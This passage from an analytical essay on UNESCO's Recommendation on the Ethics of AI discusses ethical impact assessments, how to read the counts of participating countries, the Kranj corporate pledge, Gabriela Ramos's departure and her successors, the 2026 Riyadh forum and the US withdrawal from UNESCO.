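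In an invented example of such an assessment, a city wants software that selects benefit claims for a fraud check. At the scoping stage, the benefits office has to explain what is wrong with its present checks, and whether a clearer form or two more caseworkers would solve the problem. The office still wants the software, so the city asks the supplier to test it for unfair errors on 10,000 old claims whose outcomes are known. The program wrongly flags 3% of honest claimants with steady wages and 9% of those with irregular earnings.

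Human oversight depends on staffing. A caseworker may overrule the program, but with four minutes for each file she rarely will. The office has to decide how claimants will learn that a program selected them (transparency) and who will hear their complaints (accountability). The office can answer these questions itself, but only the supplier knows what data it used to train the program. The city could require a lower error rate and access to test results in the contract, or it could drop the purchase.

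The invented city had an office willing to ask awkward questions. Real officials who complete such a form may be the ones who want the software, and the Recommendation cannot force them to publish their answers. A supplier can also refuse to disclose its data, and then the form helps only if the buyer is prepared to go elsewhere. National law could fix some of these problems by making an assessment compulsory and giving an outside body the power to check it.

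An assessment made before a purchase also cannot show what the system does afterwards. Züger, State and Winter (2026), in *Impact Matters! An Audit Method to Evaluate AI Projects and their Impact*, propose a method for that later stage. Outside auditors interview the people who run an AI project about its governance, its data and its social, environmental and economic effects, then rate the answers against published criteria. The method does not check legal compliance, and it depends on people agreeing to be interviewed. But in the invented city, auditors could use it after a year to find out whether caseworkers ever overrule the program.

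Public bodies can also ask ethical questions without UNESCO's form. Chile's public purchasing agency issued standard bidding terms for AI projects in December 2022, before the assessment there. The terms came from an initiative led by a Chilean university and the Inter-American Development Bank, and cover bias, arbitrary discrimination and personal data. UNESCO's report called such guidelines good practice and suggested adding the Recommendation's principles to them. Any influence the Recommendation has through such guidelines would not show up in a count of completed UNESCO questionnaires.

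### What the country counts mean

When the Chile report came out, UNESCO spoke of ongoing work with more than 50 countries. By mid-2025 Ramos put the number at 70, and her 2026 biography puts it at more than 80. This demand for UNESCO's help is an achievement for a non-binding text, but the totals don't show how many countries have finished an assessment or changed a policy because of one.

Countries in the total can be at very different stages. Indonesia started with a launch event in Jakarta in May 2024 (Rumah Pemilu, *Unesco Launches Instrument for Assessment of a Country's AI Readiness*). Bangladesh's report, UNDP's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report*, appeared in November 2025. Chile has published its completed assessment and acted on some of the advice, but even there the effect of the assessment is hard to separate from plans that already existed. UNESCO's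 case would be more convincing if it published the number of countries at each stage and the recommendations each government had carried out.

### Evidence from outside UNESCO

MOPAN (2025), a network of donor governments that reviews international bodies, rated UNESCO's performance using documents, a survey of its partners and other evidence. Such a review can show whether UNESCO is well run and whether its partners value its work, but finding out why a parliament passed a particular law would require studying that parliament.

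UNESCO is not the only organisation encouraging countries to adopt AI strategies, so a count of new ones does not show what its tools have changed either. Okolo and Raji found that 13 African countries had a strategy or a draft policy by July 2025. The African Union had adopted a continental strategy a year earlier, and the EU's data protection law has become a model in much of the world. Senegal and Morocco both took part in the McGovern project, but only Senegal is on the list of 13. Two countries prove little, but Morocco's case shows that a country can work with UNESCO without having a strategy.

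The most relevant outside evidence comes from an index that ranks countries on responsible AI. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) sets out the method for the index's second edition, which has 38 indicators and draws on the Recommendation, among other texts. The indicators include impact assessments, public purchasing and access to redress. Researchers look for signs that governments are carrying out their policies as well as writing them, and a country loses points if its government uses AI systems that pose an unacceptable risk. This index, built by outside researchers, is close to the comparative index that states removed from the Recommendation in 2021.

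The index can show whether a government has carried out much of the Recommendation, but not why. It has no indicator for health or international cooperation, two of the Recommendation's policy areas. Researchers could compare countries that completed a readiness assessment early with similar countries that did not, and see whether their scores differed more afterwards. They would still have to account for the fact that governments volunteer. Chile's science ministry took part because it already wanted a new policy, so researchers who made only a simple comparison would credit UNESCO with the effects of the ministry's own enthusiasm.

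## Who has carried the work on since Ramos left

Ramos left behind the two assessment tools, a series of international meetings and three networks of outside supporters. UNESCO has since merged her old post into a larger one, and the United States is about to leave the organization.

### The forums and networks she left

The Global Forum brings together governments, companies, academics and campaigners. DevelopmentAid's *The 4th Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* describes it as a place to exchange experience of AI policies and regulation, so that more countries apply the Recommendation. Only the General Conference, not the forum, can adopt standards. The Czech Republic hosted the first forum, where UNESCO launched the two tools, and Slovenia hosted the second in Kranj in February 2024. Thailand hosted the third in Bangkok in June 2025, when Ramos was running for Director-General.

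At Kranj, eight organisations signed a pledge on ethical AI: Lenovo, LG AI Research, Mastercard, Microsoft, Salesforce, Telefónica, INNIT and GSMA, the trade association of mobile phone operators. According to Arab News' *8 global tech firms commit to ethical AI in collaboration with UNESCO* (2024), they promised to guarantee human rights whenever they design, develop, buy, sell or use AI, and to deal with any harmful effects. Including buying is sensible, since a bank or phone company is more likely to buy an AI system than to build one. The article also includes an exaggerated claim that businesses had never before engaged with the UN about AI. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), another UN agency, had been inviting companies to its AI for Good summits since 2017.

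The pledge has two weaknesses. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic did not sign it at Kranj, so it left out most of the companies whose models other firms build on. UNESCO also has no power to inspect companies, so outsiders can judge whether a signatory has kept its word only from what the company discloses or what regulators, journalists and former employees reveal.

Microsoft and Telefónica, two of the signatories, also chaired the Business Council for Ethics of AI, the first of the three networks. UNESCO set it up with companies operating in Latin America, which can use it to compare their practices and try out UNESCO's methods. The Council may help companies that already want to improve, but it can't compel the others to.

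Women4Ethical AI, a network of female AI experts, presses governments and companies to give women an equal part in designing and using the technology. It follows from the Recommendation's chapter on gender. AI Ethics Experts Without Borders is meant to supply specialists to help governments use the two assessment tools. It could be the most useful of the three for poorer countries, where a single consultant may have to do several readiness assessments and few officials have time to follow up on the advice.

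### The candidacy and the departure

Mexico put Ramos forward for Director-General after a call for nominations in 2024, according to Mexico News Daily's *Meet the Mexican economist who could be the next head of UNESCO* (2025). UNESCO announced three candidates on 27 March 2025: Ramos, Khaled El-Enany of Egypt and Firmin Edouard Matoko of the Republic of the Congo, a former Assistant Director-General. The executive board, the smaller group of member states that chooses a nominee, interviewed them in public on 9 April, according to the UK National Commission for UNESCO's *Candidates for next Director-General of UNESCO announced* (2025).

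Ramos campaigned partly on the Recommendation. When she spoke to a Sri Lankan newspaper in April 2025, she cited it as evidence of what she could get done and named gender imbalances and underused heritage sites among her priorities. Kandaramage (2025), in *Leading UNESCO with inclusiveness, innovation and impact*, still described her as Assistant Director-General on 25 April.

Sources from mid-2025 conflict on whether Ramos still held that post. By October, a UNESCO notice listed Lidia Brito in the post, so Ramos must have left between late April and October. It is unclear whether she was still in charge of the sector during the Bangkok forum.

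She withdrew from the race in August. Bab Msr (2025), a website hostile to Ramos, published extracts from the letters. Mexico notified the chair of the executive board on 21 August and described the withdrawal as a way "to promote unity among members and strengthen the organization". Ramos wrote that she had made the decision "in close coordination with the Mexican government". Neither passage explains why unity required her to withdraw.

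Massala, in the African business publication Financial Afrik, called Ramos's withdrawal unexpected and thought it had turned the election into a tense duel, with Latin America as the battleground. But on 6 October the board chose El-Enany by 55 votes to 2, according to L'Orient Today's *Egyptian Khaled al-Enany brings his 'fresh perspective' to Unesco's leadership* (2025). The General Conference confirmed him in November with 172 of 174 votes (Smedley, 2025). Given those margins, Ramos would probably have lost had she stayed in, though some governments may have moved to El-Enany only because she had gone.

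Ramos has a fellowship at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and now also has a post with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford.

### Her successors

El-Enany took office on 15 November 2025. He is an Egyptologist who ran two museums in Cairo and served as Egypt's minister of antiquities, and later of tourism and antiquities. His career has been in heritage, the part of UNESCO's work that the public knows best, but ITU's *Commissioner — Khaled El-Enany* also lists him as a member of a commission on AI that the telecommunication agency runs.

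Ramos's post had no permanent holder for some time. Brito, a forest engineer from Mozambique, became Assistant Director-General for Natural Sciences in November 2023, according to OECD's *Lidia Arthur Brito*. The Japanese education ministry's chart of the secretariat, MEXT's *ユネスコ事務局（本部）の組織* (2026), marks the top posts in both natural sciences and social and human sciences as vacant in April 2026, with Brito's name in brackets beside each. By then she ran a third sector, which deals with Africa and external relations.

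Brito was therefore filling in at social and human sciences by April 2026. She was probably also filling in in October 2025, although the UNESCO notice gave her the full title, because she already had a permanent post elsewhere in the secretariat. With three sectors to run, she cannot have given AI ethics as much attention as Ramos did.

In spring 2026 UNESCO advertised for a single Assistant Director-General to oversee both the natural and the social and human sciences, rather than a direct replacement for Ramos. The post is a renewable two-year contract. Its duties, listed in UNESCO's *Assistant Director-General for Sciences* (2026), include youth policy, sport and anti-doping, philosophy and dialogue between cultures. The notice does not mention AI by name, and the closest duty is helping member states with the "ethical, legal, environmental and societal implications" of science and technology.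 UNESCO also asks for experience of politically sensitive negotiations over standards, which would be useful if states ever reopened the Recommendation.

The new head of sciences is Denise Pires de Carvalho, a Brazilian doctor. She was the first woman to lead the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro and then ran Capes, the government agency for postgraduate education (Lara Resende, 2026, *Presidente da Capes será 1ª brasileira a chefiar área de ciências*). As of 29 September 2026, she was due to start within days (Balduino, 2026, *Presidenta da Capes será primeira brasileira vice-diretora da Unesco*). When UNESCO announced the appointment, it cited her management of research programmes and her work on gender equality and fair access to science.

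Carvalho comes from medicine and university administration, whereas Ramos came from economic diplomacy and was used to negotiating with finance ministries and summit officials. As a scientist, Carvalho may be better placed to bring researchers into the work. But the merged post covers far more subjects, and she will have to divide her time between them and AI ethics.

Below this level, Irakli Khodeli headed the AI ethics unit in Ramos's last years at UNESCO. Units like his do much of the daily work with governments, so the assessments could continue while the post above them was empty. But a unit head cannot easily telephone a minister who has stopped cooperating.

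Åsa Regnér, the Deputy Director-General and a former Swedish minister for gender equality, was the most publicly prominent UNESCO official on AI in September 2026. She represented UNESCO at the fourth Global Forum, shortly before Carvalho was due to start.

### The Riyadh forum

Saudi Arabia hosted the forum in Riyadh from 14 to 17 September 2026. It organised the event with the International Center for AI Research and Ethics (ICAIRE), a Saudi institution under UNESCO's auspices, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia to Host Fourth UNESCO Global Forum*. More than 60 ministers and international representatives attended.

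A closed-door ministerial meeting on 15 September led to a joint statement by Saudi Arabia, UNESCO and ICAIRE. Regnér chaired the meeting with Abdullah Alghamdi, president of the Saudi Data and AI Authority and chairman of ICAIRE's board, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, UNESCO, ICAIRE Call for Stronger International Cooperation on AI Ethics* (2026). Alghamdi also represented Saudi Arabia there, so he had a role in two of the three parties that issued the statement.

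The statement supports the Recommendation but adds little to it. According to allAfrica's detailed account, *Une déclaration internationale appelle à un déploiement 'éthique, sûr et durable'* (2026), the participants wanted countries to keep using the Recommendation as a common framework and UNESCO to give more help with national strategies. They also called for particular attention to developing countries, especially in Africa, and for narrower gaps in access to AI infrastructure. The account mentions no deadlines, funding or new reporting duties.

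It does not mention human rights either, although they come first among the Recommendation's values. The passages it quotes refer to human well-being, sustainable development and the common good. The full statement may well say more, but the wording matters because governments argued in 2021 over whether human rights come before local customs.

Alghamdi came close to reopening that argument in his opening speech. He said countries should govern AI by common principles while adapting their policies to national priorities and cultural contexts, according to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026). Much of this is unobjectionable, but if a government invokes its culture to justify something the Recommendation rejects, such as mass surveillance, a voluntary standard has no way to settle who is right.

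Regnér told the delegates that AI governance "struggles to keep pace" with the technology and that the forum would look at how to put principles into practice. El-Enany had been more optimistic before the forum in Al Riyadh Daily's *UNESCO Director-General Values Partnership with Saudi Arabia*, where he welcomed Saudi Arabia's efforts on ethical AI and said that countries were increasingly turning the Recommendation into policies, strategies and institutions.

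Neither allAfrica nor Xinhua mentions Women4Ethical AI, the Business Council or AI Ethics Experts Without Borders in its report on the forum. Both reports are short and mostly about ministers and officials, so the omissions are only weak evidence about whether the networks are still active. The forum and the joint statement are the clearest signs that the wider programme has continued since Ramos left.

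Human rights campaigners had objected to Riyadh as a venue for UN meetings before. In 2017 Human Rights Watch criticised UNESCO for holding a forum of non-governmental organisations there, because Saudi Arabia did not allow independent ones to operate and jailed human rights advocates. Human Rights Watch's *UN Censors Criticism of Saudi Arabia at Internet Conference* (2025) accused UN officials of removing criticism of the Saudi government from the official record of a UN conference on internet governance, held in Riyadh in December 2024, and of retaliating against civil society groups.

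Those complaints concern earlier events and do not show that anyone censored the AI forum. They still raise a fair question about it because, under the Recommendation, governments should involve civil society in decisions about AI. Saudi activists would have taken a serious risk by criticising their government's use of AI in Riyadh. UNESCO's defence would be that a standard meant for every country cannot be discussed only in democracies, and that critics can at least quote the text to a host that has publicly endorsed it. That defence is stronger when critics can attend and speak freely.

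### The American withdrawal

The United States announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026, as UN News reported in *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (2025). This will be its third withdrawal. The country rejoined in July 2023, so it will have been a member for about three and a half of the Recommendation's first five years.

The State Department justified the US withdrawal by objecting to UNESCO's admission of Palestine in 2011. Both Democratic and Republican administrations had opposed the admission, as Cottiero and Haggard point out in *Here We Go Again* (2025). According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The U.S. Is Withdrawing From UNESCO for the Third Time*, the department said that admitting Palestine had contributed to anti-Israel rhetoric in the organisation, which Azoulay denied. The department also complained of "divisive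 social and cultural causes" and too much attention to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. None of these stated reasons concerned AI, but the administration's separate objections to global AI rules made American support for the Recommendation unlikely anyway.

The United States supplied about 8% of UNESCO's budget in October 2025, according to Reuters' *UN cultural agency votes for new chief after US withdrawal*. After the board's vote, APA News reported that El-Enany expected a cut of 8% to 11% and had promised to consult every member state on a plan during his first 100 days. The loss is much smaller than in 2011, when the United States stopped paying its dues over Palestine and UNESCO lost more than a fifth of its budget. Azoulay later found other funding.

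Neither estimate shows how much of the cut will fall on AI ethics. Outside donors pay for part of that work, as the McGovern Foundation did for the assessment in Chile, so some country studies could continue even if the regular budget shrinks. But donors tend to prefer projects with a clear end, and a government that has finished its assessment may need years of advice from permanent staff. Merging the two science posts saves one senior salary, about US$249,000 a year at the advertised starting rate, which covers only a small part of the gap.

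The withdrawal does not release Microsoft, Mastercard or Salesforce from the pledge they made at Kranj, because they signed it on their own behalf. But UNESCO will have less contact with the government that has the most power to regulate them.
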